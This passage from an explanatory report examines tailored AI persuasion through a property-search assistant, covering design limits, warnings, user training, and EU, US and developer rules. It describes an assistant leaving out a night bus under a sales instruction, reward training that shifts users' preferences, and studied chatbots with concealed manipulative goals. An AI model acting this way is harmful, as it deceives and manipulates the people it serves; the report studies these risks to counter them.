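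*SusBench* (2025), which tests AI agents on websites with manipulative designs, found signs that the agents fall for some of the same tricks as people. It suggests using agents for a first round of testing before any experiment with humans, but warns that they lack emotions, fatigue and wandering attention, which manipulative designs exploit. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (2026) sensibly addresses this by comparing published results from people with simulated users' decisions about whether to rely on an AI answer or look it up.

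For the home-search assistant, an auditor could use simulated buyers to hold 10,000 conversations overnight and pick out the few hundred in which the assistant left out the bus. The auditor could then show those descriptions to people looking for a flat, show others the same descriptions with the bus included, and ask both groups how well they would expect to sleep there.

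## Limit tailoring by design

Suppose an audit finds that the assistant hides the night bus from buyers who want quiet. The operator could add a warning to the page, but Maya would still have to work out what is missing. The operator could also act earlier, by changing what the assistant stores, which claims it may make, what its training rewards or what Maya can switch off. Each of these changes removes some useful personalisation and can fail.

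### Store less and forget sooner

Gârbacea favours personalisation but would still limit data collection to what is necessary. Often the assistant can store a requirement and discard the reason for it. If Maya explains that she has slept badly since her divorce, "quiet bedroom" is enough to filter the listings. Keeping a record of the divorce would mainly help someone who wanted to influence her when she was vulnerable.

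Storing less about users would probably lose some of the benefit of personalisation, which Gârbacea puts at 15 to 30% over generic models on a standard set of tasks. But memory can also lead people to disclose more than the task needs. In the five-day trial of relationship advice by Akbulut and colleagues, people whose chatbot remembered earlier sessions disclosed 3.34 personal details per session on average, compared with 3.04 for those with no personalisation. That gap narrowly missed statistical significance, but disclosure also rose faster from day to day in the memory group. Participants' own ratings of how much they had disclosed showed no such difference, so an operator should count what people reveal rather than rely on their impressions.

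Deleting the fields that record sensitive traits such as health, religion or politics isn't enough to exclude them, because a model can infer some traits from messages that never state them, as Zaman and Garimella found. An operator can tell the model to use only what people have stated, as Akbulut and colleagues did, but outsiders can't easily check that it complies. Exclusion can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. For example, a wheelchair user needs the assistant to remember "step-free access", even though the phrase reveals something about their health.

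An assistant can also let old preferences expire. In the earlier arithmetic, Maya's five choices of the quiet flat kept outweighing her newer choices of the flat by the station. Suppose the assistant instead halves the weight of each choice every six months. When she returns after a year, the five old choices count for a quarter as much, and the estimate that she mainly wants quiet has fallen from 99.7% to 82%. A single choice of the flat by the station then lowers it to 42%. However, buyers whose tastes haven't changed must answer some questions again. Expiry achieves little if the operator has already trained a model on the old choices, because deleting them doesn't change the model.

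Finally, the operator can promote flats without using what it learned while helping Maya. OpenAI's policy of not using memories to choose advertisements partly does this. The property website could have one model describe flats using Maya's profile but no information about fees, and another write labelled promotions using only the facts about the flat. In the worked audit, the assistant left out the bus when it had both the profile and the sales instruction, so separating them should prevent that. The promotions would be less relevant and would probably earn less. The separation fails if both models can read the conversation, or if the first one learns from bookings which flats are profitable.

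### Require evidence before preference

Under AI Realtor's formula, a buyer's strong preference for quiet could make up for weak evidence that a home was quiet. A safer rule keeps the two separate. The assistant may claim a feature only if its score, s, is at least 0.5, and the buyer's ratings decide only the order of the claims that pass. If a feature fails and the buyer rated it 4 or 5, the assistant tells the buyer that the feature is not established.

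| Feature | s | Claim allowed? | Maya's description | Daniel's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 0.62 | Yes | First (rated 3) | Second (rated 3) |
| Near transport | 0.60 | Yes | Second (rated 1) | First (rated 5) |
| Quiet | 0.45 | No | "Not established" (rated 5) | Left out (rated 1) |
| Storage | 0.35 | No | Left out (rated 3) | "Not established" (rated 5) |

Maya now reads that the flat is bright and near transport, and that the website has no confirmed information on whether it is quiet, the feature she values most. Daniel gets the same two selling points in the opposite order, with a similar note about storage.

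The word "quiet" also becomes equally reliable for both buyers. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the assistant now describes the same 50% of flats as quiet to both, instead of 70% to Maya and 30% to Daniel. Out of every 100 flats, it no longer tells Maya that the 20 with scores between 0.3 and 0.5 are quiet. If the scores were accurate probabilities, eight of those 20 would actually be quiet. She can still find them, because the assistant has told her that the question is open and could offer to ask the seller.

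The rule is only as good as the scores, which in AI Realtor reflect how estate agents write. An operator could also lower the threshold until almost every claim passes. If a description has room for only one claim, the order again determines which one Maya reads. A language model might still call the flat "peaceful" in the description, so a separate check has to compare the finished text with the list of permitted claims.

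"Not established" can also mislead. The website has information that a night bus runs under the bedroom window, so telling Maya only that it has no evidence the bedroom is quiet would be evasive.

### Give everyone the same material facts

A fixed core would prevent omissions like that of the night bus. It is a list of material facts and drawbacks that appears in every description, whatever the user's profile contains. For this flat it might include the price, the floor area, the £310 monthly service charge and the night bus. Tailoring would then affect only order, detail and style. Maya would read about the bus first, along with its timetable and the type of glazing, while Daniel would start with the service charge and its yearly total of £3,720.

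Gârbacea draws a similar boundary. Tone, length, format and technical level may vary freely, personalisation on sensitive subjects or for vulnerable people needs safeguards, and factual accuracy and safety-critical information must be the same for everyone. Gârbacea also lets emphasis vary, reasoning that it mainly affects the user. But emphasis alone misled Maya about the bus, so a rule about accuracy also needs a list of what the description must include.

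An operator that earns a fee on each sale has a reason to keep that list short. Complaints and withdrawn offers would be a better guide to what matters than the sales team's opinion. Using the same headings for every flat also helps, because a line such as "Night noise: not checked" makes a gap visible. A table may be a good default format, since sponsored recommendations fell sharply in *Just Ask for a Table* when users asked for one.

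A fixed core makes descriptions longer, which is inconvenient on a phone and more so in a voice assistant. It also leaves the operator some influence over the order of the options, but in the ebook experiment by Salvi and colleagues, putting sponsored books first had only a small effect when the chatbot described every book neutrally. Soft wording is probably the greater risk. "Well served by buses at all hours" technically discloses the night bus but makes it sound like a benefit, so the operator should keep the wording of the drawbacks fixed as well as the list.

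### Change what training rewards

No list of rules covers everything a model might do, so the choice of training reward also matters. A model rewarded for bookings, approval or time spent on the website can earn that reward either by satisfying Maya's preferences or by changing them.

Suppose the website has few quiet flats, and each conversation about them leads to a viewing 10% of the time. It has plenty of flats on lively streets, but a conversation about those leads to a viewing only 2% of the time. If the assistant spent three conversations praising city life, with no viewings, and she came to like it, each later conversation about the lively flats would lead to a viewing 20% of the time. Over ten conversations, serving her existing preference produces 1 viewing on average and changing it produces 1.4. Changing it produces more viewings whenever there are more than six conversations.

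The assistant doesn't have to plan any of this, because training reinforces whatever behaviour earned more reward. A reward that counts only the current conversation would remove the incentive in this example, but not every incentive to manipulate. The model that Williams and colleagues trained learned to encourage harmful plans because some users immediately approved of the encouragement.

One proposed remedy is to penalise a system for changing users' preferences. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll and colleagues trained recommender systems on simulated users whose tastes shifted in response to what they saw. The penalty encouraged recommendations that suited not only a user's changed tastes but also their original tastes and those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The researchers then scored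 the recommendations by all three sets of tastes.

| Tastes used to score the recommendations | Ordinary reward | Reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Those that users ended up with | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those that users started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those that random recommendations would have produced | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The ordinary system's recommendations were worthless when judged by the tastes users started with, although the system looks better if the designer checks only how satisfied users are at the end. The penalty avoided nearly all of this damage but reduced final satisfaction by about 30%. It worked about as well when the researchers trained the system on an estimate of how users change, as a real company would have to.

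Real people are harder to predict than simulated ones, and some changes of preference are good. If Maya learns that a lively street would save her an hour's travel a day and changes her mind, a penalty that doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones counts that against the assistant. Gârbacea also warns of the opposite danger, that satisfying people's current preferences too perfectly may leave them no reason to change.

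Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt propose path-specific objectives, which give the assistant no reward for changing the user, rather than penalising the change. The designer draws a diagram of the causal routes from the assistant's answer to its reward. Along one route, the flat suits Maya and she books a viewing. Along another, the answer changes what she wants, and then she books. Training counts only the first route, by estimating how she would have responded if her preferences had developed without the assistant's influence. Each conversation about lively streets would then earn credit for a 2% chance of a viewing instead of 20%. Seven of them would earn credit for 0.14 viewings, compared with 1 for serving her existing preference.

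Maya's tastes could still drift as a side effect, because this objective doesn't penalise drift. The designer also has to choose which routes of influence to exclude. Excluding changes to her preferences wouldn't stop the assistant from leaving out the night bus, because that omission works through her beliefs. But if training ignored every effect on her beliefs, it would also stop rewarding the assistant for telling her anything useful.

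Delayed feedback addresses the bus problem more directly. The website could ask Maya to rate the assistant after a month in the flat, when she knows what the nights are like, instead of right after she reads the description. Such ratings arrive slowly and in small numbers, and they partly reflect luck, such as who lives upstairs. In *RLHS* (2025), Kaiqu Liang and colleagues avoid the wait by simulating the outcome of the advice and showing it to raters before they judge the advice.

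Liang and colleagues tested their method on language models, including in a shopping setting, and the models gave more helpful advice than ones trained on immediate ratings. The work on penalties used recommender systems, and Farquhar and colleagues proposed a general framework that they did not test on a language model. Simulated feedback can mislead, because a simulation that left out the night bus would produce satisfied residents.

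### Let users inspect and switch off the profile

Gârbacea recommends that users be able to view, correct and delete what the system has learned about them, and that preferences they enter themselves override inferred ones. Akbulut and colleagues would also let people find and remove details they have disclosed. These controls remove little useful personalisation and may improve it, because Maya can correct a profile that still lists her as working from home. But if she deletes "wants quiet" and the old conversation remains, the model can infer the same preference again.

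Akbulut and colleagues cite a dashboard by Yida Chen and colleagues that shows users what a language model seems to have inferred about them. Small classifiers, called probes, estimate the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the model's internal activity. The dashboard shows these estimates beside the chat, and the user can change one and see how the answers change. This can reveal assumptions that nobody wrote down. But a probe detects only what it was trained to detect, so this dashboard wouldn't show that the model treats Maya as easily hurried. The dashboard also needs access to the model's internals, which a website that rents its model from another company may not have.

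People may not look at a dashboard for long, either. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes an interface that points out manipulation during a chat. The 12 people who tried an early version rarely used a panel that listed every tactic so far, and some found it overwhelming. They paid more attention to small tags under individual messages. The property website could likewise put the relevant profile entry, and a button to change it, next to the claim it affected.

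An off switch should remove the instructions to personalise as well as the data, as *Sensed but Not Told* recommends for sensors. In that experiment, 92% of the chatbot's replies contained a question when sensing was off, compared with 68% when it was on, so the two modes can feel like different assistants. A simple check is whether Maya, with personalisation off, gets the same range of answers as a new visitor. The switch doesn't protect users if the operator makes the untailored service so poor that nobody uses it. Search filters and the fixed core should therefore work in both modes.

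A button could also let users request the case against a flat, which they seem unlikely to do unprompted. Even when DISARM warned people that a chatbot was manipulating them, they asked for another perspective in only 5.5% of their messages. The answer would mention the night bus, provided that the model has all the facts and no sales instruction. If the sales instruction is still in its prompt, the model might raise only minor objections, such as the colour of the kitchen. On some subjects, such as vaccine safety, asking for the opposing case could also make a weak position look stronger than it is.

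An explanation of why a user sees a claim should come from the software's record of how it selected that claim, because the model's own account may be plausible but untrue. A useful explanation might read "South-facing windows; listed first because you rated light above transport". *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* (Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues, 2021) criticises Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" button for giving superficial information, and only to users who ask for it.

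### Tell people that an AI is talking to them

Warnings come last, after the system has written the message. The simplest warning states that an AI wrote it, and several governments have adopted or proposed rules requiring this kind of warning.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o supporting one of four policies. They told some participants that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label, and the data are consistent with anything from a fall of 1.7 to a rise of 2.0. Most participants believed the labels, so disbelief can't explain the result.

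Labels don't seem to remove the advantage of tailoring either. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a study in which ChatGPT's messages were generally more persuasive when they matched the reader's psychological profile, even if the reader knew an AI had written them.

An AI label may add nothing to what people in a chat already know. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points with no label and 13.1 with a prominent AI label. At least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI, and 29.5% of those shown no label remembered seeing one.

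### Tell people what the system is trying to do

A third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment saw the same AI label along with the chatbot's instructions: the position it would argue for, the method it would use, and the order to conceal its goal. Their opinions shifted by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. They wrote slightly more messages than the unlabelled group, didn't end the conversation sooner, and reported arguing back more in their heads.

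The experiment can't show which part of the notice mattered. Learning that someone had ordered the chatbot to hide its goal may have put people off more than learning what the goal was, and an honest campaign would have no such order to disclose. The effect may also wear off as people get used to these notices. The notices work only if operators tell the truth, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want them to be binding and open to audit.

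Telling people that a message targets them has worked less well. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) showed people political advertisements, some of which matched their openness to new experience. Half the matching advertisements came with a pop-up warning about targeting. Participants rated how persuasive each advertisement was, from 1 to 5.

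| Study | Participants | Not targeted | Targeted | Targeted, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 666 | 2.47 | 2.68 | 2.66 |
| 2a | 432 | 2.59 | 2.74 | 2.71 |
| 2b | 669 | 2.65 | 2.84 | 2.76 |

Carrella and colleagues conclude that the warning had practically no effect, because its effect in all three studies was within 0.126 points of zero. That range is generous, since the advantage of targeting was only about 0.15 to 0.21 points. In their statistical models, the warning's effect was between an eighth and about a third of that advantage, though only the last study's result was statistically significant. Some readers may even have taken the pop-up as confirmation that the advertisement suited them. The ratings also don't show whether anybody changed their mind.

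How persuasive people find a chatbot can differ from how much it changes their opinions. *Sensed but Not Told* found that people rated the chatbot less persuasive after they learned about the sensors, but found no sign that their opinions moved less. The evidence is weak, but it is a reason to measure changes in opinion as well as impressions of the chatbot.

The largest effect came from warnings during the conversation. DISARM tagged a chatbot's manipulative replies and explained the tactic and motive behind them. In its main experiment, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering them towards risky investments. Their beliefs moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards that aim without warnings, and 3.3 points with DISARM.

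This would be hard to reproduce in a real product because the tags came from the chatbot's own plan, in which it recorded the tactic it was about to use. When the researchers tried to detect tactics from the text alone, two human coders agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model hardly agreed with them. A browser extension that Maya installed herself would have only the text. The experiment also had no group in which DISARM tagged an honest chatbot, so it can't show whether people became more discerning or simply distrusted anything tagged.

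### Train people to recognise persuasion

People can learn to recognise tailored advertising without the operator's cooperation. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues had women complete a short questionnaire about their extraversion and told them how they compared with other people. The women then judged which of ten beauty advertisements suited their personality type, and were right 90% of the time, compared with 64% for women who had received feedback on an unrelated trait. In a second experiment, completing the questionnaire, which made participants think about their own extraversion, helped even without feedback, but reading a description of the trait did not.

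The researchers measured whether people could recognise advertisements aimed at them, not whether they resisted them. A woman who correctly identifies such an advertisement may still buy the lipstick. The questionnaire also covered the exact trait that the advertisements targeted, whereas Maya would have to guess which of her traits the assistant was using.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured resistance to AI persuasion. Some of the 274 participants spent about 15 minutes on a game in which they played a language model in training, choosing the next word and picking the answers that people would prefer. The others watched a video on the history of AI. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, asked for money without giving a cause, or promoted particular hotels. The game group had 42% lower odds of being persuaded than the video group.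 If half of the video group had been persuaded, for example, about 37% of the game group would have been.

The data are consistent with a reduction in odds of 4% to 65%, and no real money changed hands. Scores for AI literacy and trust didn't explain the effect. The game included examples of emotional appeals and personalised persuasion, so it may simply have put people on their guard. The training reduced persuasion for the charity as well as for the chatbot with no cause, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that this general resistance could weaken useful persuasion too. For example, Maya might be slower to believe the assistant when it warns her about the bus.

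### Disclosure compared with limits on the system

Warnings and training make people believe a message less, but they don't supply the information it left out. In the earlier example of light and quiet flats, a good warning would correct a trusting buyer's estimate of how likely a light flat is to be quiet, but it wouldn't show her which flats are quiet, as a fixed core would.

Similarly, in the ebook experiment, leaving out the instruction to persuade reduced choices of sponsored books far more than adding "Sponsored" labels and a warning did.

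Limits on the system also don't depend on how alert Maya is, and an auditor can test them with paired profiles. But somebody has to define them in advance. That is feasible for flats, because the list of things that can be wrong with a flat is fairly stable. Nobody could write an agreed list of material facts for immigration policy, so a notice of who is arguing, for what and on whose instructions is probably more practical there. Maya asked the health app to persuade her, so an honest description of its methods and an off switch would protect her better than a ban on persuasion.

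## Check the system against laws and company rules

Some limits an operator might build into an assistant are already legal duties. Which ones apply depends on where the users live and whether the assistant is selling or campaigning. The property website is British, and Britain has its own ban on misleading omissions, but suppose the website launches the same assistant in Ireland and Illinois. Suppose a political party also adapts the software for a referendum on expanding night buses. The party's chatbot tells Daniel that the plan would shorten his journey home. It tells Maya that the new buses would be electric, but not that one would run down her street.

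### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since 2 February 2025, including harmful manipulation of anyone (Article 5(1)(a)) and harmful exploitation of certain vulnerabilities (Article 5(1)(b)). Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* gives the most detailed interpretation of both bans. It isn't binding, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, points out in *Prohibited practices*, and authorities have to assess each case separately. The Commission wants them to interpret the bans narrowly because violations carry the Act's highest fines.

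Article 5(1)(a) applies only if someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system, which the website clearly does. The other three conditions, which concern the technique, its effect on behaviour and the resulting harm, must all hold too.

The technique must be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. Leaving out the night bus could qualify, because the Commission counts misleading information as deceptive even if it isn't false. The Commission also lists misdirection as a subliminal technique, where drawing attention to some content stops people noticing other content. Praising the sunny living room so that Maya doesn't think about noise comes fairly close to that.

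The ban applies even if nobody intended the manipulation, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also notes. It covers a system that learned manipulative behaviour from its training data or from human feedback. It does not cover merely incidental manipulation if the provider took suitable precautions, so records of earlier tests could help an operator's defence.

The technique must also materially distort behaviour. It has to appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. In the Commission's view, an informed decision requires knowing the risks and benefits of each option. Authorities normally consider an average member of the group the system targets, but they may consider a particular individual if the manipulation is highly personalised. This could matter to Maya, because an average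 buyer might not care about a bus.

The ban's last condition is that significant harm has occurred or is reasonably likely, and most tailored sales talk doesn't meet it. The harm may be physical, psychological or financial. The Commission suggests weighing how severe and widespread it is, how vulnerable the people affected are, and whether it lasts. A wasted Saturday isn't significant harm. Buying a flat in which Maya can't sleep is expensive and hard to undo, but she would probably have visited it first, and an authority would still need a plausible link between the description and the purchase. The authority would have a stronger case if the assistant had done the same to thousands of buyers.

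Article 5(1)(b) covers people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. An authority doesn't have to show that their ability to make an informed decision was impaired, but it still has to show distorted behaviour and significant harm. Daniel's tight budget probably doesn't put him in this group, though serious debt or temporary unemployment might. Loneliness doesn't count because it can happen to anyone, and a recent bereavement may not count for the same reason. Exploiting either could still breach Article 5(1)(a).

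The EU amended the Act in July 2026. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports that this added two prohibitions to Article 5, which apply from 2 December 2026. They cover sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, so they don't affect the flat. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains that the amendment left the start date of the Act's transparency duties unchanged. These include designing chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI. The website should comply, but this probably won't make the assistant less persuasive, because AI labels had little effect in experiments.

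### Truthful messages that fall outside the ban

The Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, in which the system is open about its objectives, gives relevant and accurate information, and helps people judge it for themselves. Advertising that uses AI to match people's preferences is not manipulative in itself.

Consent can also affect whether the ban applies. The Commission would allow a language-learning app to use even subliminal techniques if it did so openly and its users freely agreed. It also says the ban doesn't apply to a therapeutic chatbot that uses them to help people stop smoking, because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it. The app that reminds Maya about her blood-pressure tablets is therefore unlikely to fall under the ban.

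The table applies Article 5 and EU consumer law to some of the earlier examples, plus one about a loan. A court might disagree with the less certain entries.

| Message | Article 5 of the AI Act | EU consumer law |
|---|---|---|
| Maya reads about light first and Daniel about the station, but both read about the bus and the service charge | Outside the ban | Lawful |
| The assistant praises the light to Maya and leaves out the bus | Probably outside | Probably a misleading omission |
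| It alarms her every day about a lease with four months to run | Probably outside | Possibly misleading or aggressive |
| It uses Daniel's serious debts to sell him a loan that will ruin him | Probably banned | Probably unfair |
| The health app makes Maya feel guilty about missed tablets, as she asked | Outside the ban | Lawful if she knew what to expect |

The second row matters most to an operator, because a lawyer who checks the assistant only against the AI Act might approve an omission that older law forbids.

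### Consumer law and the missing bus

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits traders from leaving out material information that an average consumer needs, if the omission is likely to lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The directive doesn't require significant harm, and an authority doesn't have to prove that the omission changed anyone's behaviour.

The decision can also be minor. In *Trento Sviluppo*, a 2013 case about a supermarket's laptop offer, the EU's Court of Justice held that even deciding to enter the shop counts. Booking a viewing very probably counts too. The Commission also cites the case to show that accurate information can mislead.

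Tailoring weakens the operator's legal position. When a trader directs a practice at a particular group, the directive applies the standard of an average member of that group. The operator would struggle to argue that people who asked for quiet don't mind a night bus, even if it could argue that ordinary buyers don't. Its own user profiles would be evidence of what was material to those buyers who asked for quiet.

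The directive also lets countries set stricter rules for property, so the website has to check each country's law on selling homes before launching there.

Consumer law deals less well with steering that involves no omission. In an experiment by Zac and Gal, 265 people had €15 to spend on clothing from Amazon and could keep the change. Those who used a chatbot spent more than those who used ordinary search. People whose chatbot was instructed to steer them towards expensive products spent over a euro more on average, but the products had no better user ratings. The chatbots drew attention to established brands, and the one with steering instructions used slightly warmer language. Zac and Gal argue that traditional consumer law concentrates on false claims, omissions and recognisable advertisements, while these chatbots influence people through exposure and framing.

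The assistant could do the same by giving Maya complete, accurate descriptions of ten flats and always starting with the most expensive. EU law would already require the website to tell her if sellers had paid for higher positions in the list, but its duty would be much less clear if the model had learned to put expensive flats first because they earn larger fees.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

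On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would keep the directive's substance, including the rules on misleading omissions, and add new rules for digital markets. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to agree on a text. The proposed rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force, so the website doesn't have to follow them yet.

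According to *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026), Article 10 of the act would prohibit any trader from designing or operating an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The EU's existing ban on such interfaces covers only online platforms. A chatbot's reply might count as part of the interface, but the wording seems to fit buttons and menus better than a reply that leaves out a fact.

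The Commission would also gain the power to fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some cross-border breaches. Countries could keep stricter rules for property.

Article 12 of the proposal covers only profiling of minors and profiling with sensitive data, so it does less to prevent the exploitation of people's circumstances than earlier documents suggested it would. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act* (2025) records that the 2025 consultation named targeting that exploits personal problems, financial difficulty or negative mental states. The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities.

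A separate article widens the general test of vulnerability to include any misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement. A recently bereaved buyer might meet that test, but one who is merely tired probably wouldn't. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues that online vulnerability depends on the situation, since exhaustion, loneliness or financial pressure can change how anyone responds. Domínguez de Olazábal also objects that the proposal's main remedy for addictive features, including some AI interactions, is to let users turn them off. The Commission had considered turning them off by default, but rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models.

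Article 26 would regulate software that can conclude contracts for consumers. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that users would choose whether to confirm every contract, only some, or none. Regardless of that choice, the agent would have to tell the user and get their confirmation if its provider is paid for proposing a contract or has a conflict of interest.

An assistant that only describes flats and books viewings probably falls outside this rule. If the website let it reserve a flat on Maya's behalf, the sales fee would have to appear before she confirmed, when it could still affect her choice. But disclosing the fee wouldn't tell her about the bus. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) calls for careful study of whether the proposal protects people well enough from AI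 agents and personalised pricing.

### Profiles and advertising in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the profile itself. The website needs a legal basis for each use of Maya's data. A legal basis for using it to find her a quiet flat doesn't automatically cover using it to sell her a mattress. She also has an absolute right to object to profiling for direct marketing.

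The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or political opinions, and using it usually requires explicit consent. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that information can be sensitive even if it reveals such a trait only indirectly. So if the assistant guesses from the times of Maya's messages that she has a sleep disorder, the website may be processing health data, even though she never mentioned her health.

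The Court also ruled against Meta in 2023 over personalised advertising. According to the Commission's guidelines, the Court found that Meta needed users' consent because it combined so much data from outside its social network. A property website that buys browsing data to improve its profiles could need consent for the same reason. Separate proposed amendments to the GDPR were still going through the legislative process in July 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

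Even if users consent, the Digital Services Act also bans online platforms from showing them advertisements based on profiling with sensitive data, or advertisements based on any profiling if the platform knows with reasonable certainty that they are minors. A website that publishes other people's listings is probably an online platform, unless it is a small business. An estate agent's website that lists only its own flats probably isn't, though Article 12 of the Digital Fairness Act would extend both rules to it.

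Under that ban, an advertisement is something the platform promotes for payment. A sponsored flat clearly counts, but the assistant's ordinary answer to Maya's question probably doesn't, even if the website later earns a fee from the sale. The website could therefore break the ban by using her inferred sleep disorder to choose a sponsored flat, while using it in an ordinary answer would fall under the GDPR alone.

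### The political version

Consumer law doesn't protect Maya from the party's chatbot, because the party isn't selling her anything. Article 5 of the AI Act applies outside commerce, but it would be hard to show that one misleading answer about buses caused significant harm. The Act also classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence how people vote. High-risk systems are subject to duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, but Addleshaw Goddard says the changes made in 2026 included later deadlines for these systems.

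The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, is more useful. It allows online targeting with personal data only under three conditions. The party must have collected the data from the person concerned, that person must have agreed explicitly and separately to its use for political advertising, and the party may not use sensitive data to profile people.

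The party therefore can't buy Maya's home-search profile from the property website, even if she ticked a box there. It may use her wish for quiet if she told the party about it and agreed to political targeting. It can't infer from her messages that she leans left and choose its arguments accordingly, because political opinions are sensitive data.

None of this requires the chatbot to give both sides. An argument about electric buses is lawful even if it omits the route, as long as the party labels it as political advertising and gives the required information about who paid for it. The regulation also may not cover a general-purpose chatbot that favours one side when no party has paid for or requested this, because its answers may not be political advertising.

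Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertising in the EU when the regulation took effect. This removed a lot of targeting, but it also gives campaigns a reason to talk to voters through their own chatbots.

### The United States

The US has no general counterpart to Article 5, but the FTC enforces a much older law against deceptive and unfair commercial practices. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something important to their choice. When a company aims a practice at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. As in Europe, the website would find it hard to argue that the bus was unimportant to buyers who had asked for quiet.

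A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. This could cover pressure without misleading claims, such as using a buyer's panic about eviction to rush them into a purchase. The company running the website would reply that buyers can avoid the injury by visiting the flat. The FTC's powers concern commerce, so they don't cover the party's chatbot. The US Constitution also gives political speech strong protection.

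In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to provide information about their companion chatbots, including how they make money from keeping users engaged. The orders were part of a study and weren't accusations that any of the companies had broken the law.

The Fair Housing Act restricts tailoring much more directly. It prohibits statements about a home for sale or rent that indicate a preference based on race, colour, religion, sex, disability, national origin or family status. AI Realtor described one Chicago flat as perfect for a single mother, which refers to both sex and family status. The description was tailored to appeal to a particular buyer, but courts consider how an ordinary reader would understand the words. A commercial website would be much safer describing only the flat and not the kind of person who should live there.

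Choosing which homes to show can also be illegal. If the assistant guesses a buyer's ethnicity from a name and recommends different neighbourhoods as a result, that is called steering, and American courts have long treated it as discrimination. The federal Fair Housing Act doesn't protect students as a group, so hiding garden flats from Daniel because he seems to be a student would not by itself break it.

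The US Justice Department applied this law to automated targeting in 2022, when it sued Meta, alleging that the company's algorithms used protected characteristics in deciding who saw housing advertisements. Meta settled, stopped using one of its audience-building tools for such advertisements, and agreed to build a system to reduce differences between the audience an advertiser chose and the people who saw the advertisement. Because the case concerned who saw a message, the settlement leaves open how the law applies to a chatbot that shows everyone the same flat but describes it differently to different people.

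States have written narrower rules for chatbots. Since 2019 it has been illegal in California to mislead people into thinking a bot is human in order to sell them something or influence their vote. This covers both the property assistant and the party's chatbot. A 2025 Maine law requires businesses to tell consumers that they are talking to a chatbot if they might reasonably think it is human. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots excludes those used only for customer service, so it probably doesn't apply to the property assistant.

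Utah's 2025 law on mental-health chatbots comes closest to regulating tailoring itself. Such a chatbot must clearly identify any advertisement for a product. The supplier may not use what the user says to decide whether to show an advertisement or to customise how it appears. A similar rule for property websites would stop the assistant from using Maya's request for quiet to promote a sponsored flat, though the assistant could still use that request to search the listings.

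### What the developers allow

An operator that rents a model also agrees to the developer's terms. OpenAI's usage policies, revised in October 2025, prohibit using its models to manipulate or deceive people, exploit their vulnerabilities or run political campaigns. Anthropic relaxed its political rules in September 2025 but kept its bans on deceptive political uses and voter targeting. The party's chatbot would break both sets of rules, even in a country where it was legal. Google's generative AI policy prohibits fraud and misleading claims about democratic processes, so it restricts less of what a truthful but selective campaign would do.

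These rules are harder to apply to the property assistant. Recommending flats is an ordinary commercial use, and the system prompt instruction "encourage viewings of partner properties" looks harmless. The developer would need the kind of comparison described earlier to find out that this instruction makes the assistant leave out the bus when it talks to people who want quiet.

The companies' rules on advertising differ more. When OpenAI announced advertisements in January 2026, it said it wouldn't place them near sensitive subjects such as health or politics. Meta began using conversations with its AI to personalise advertisements in December 2025, initially only outside the EU, Britain and South Korea. It excluded conversations about subjects such as religion, health and politics. If Maya asked Meta's assistant about flats, she might see advertisements for removal firms, but a conversation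 about insomnia shouldn't affect which advertisements she sees. An outsider can't easily check how Meta sorts a message that mentions both.

### Thresholds for dangerous persuasion

Developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities that would make a model too dangerous to release without extra protection. Developers disagree about whether to include persuasion among them.

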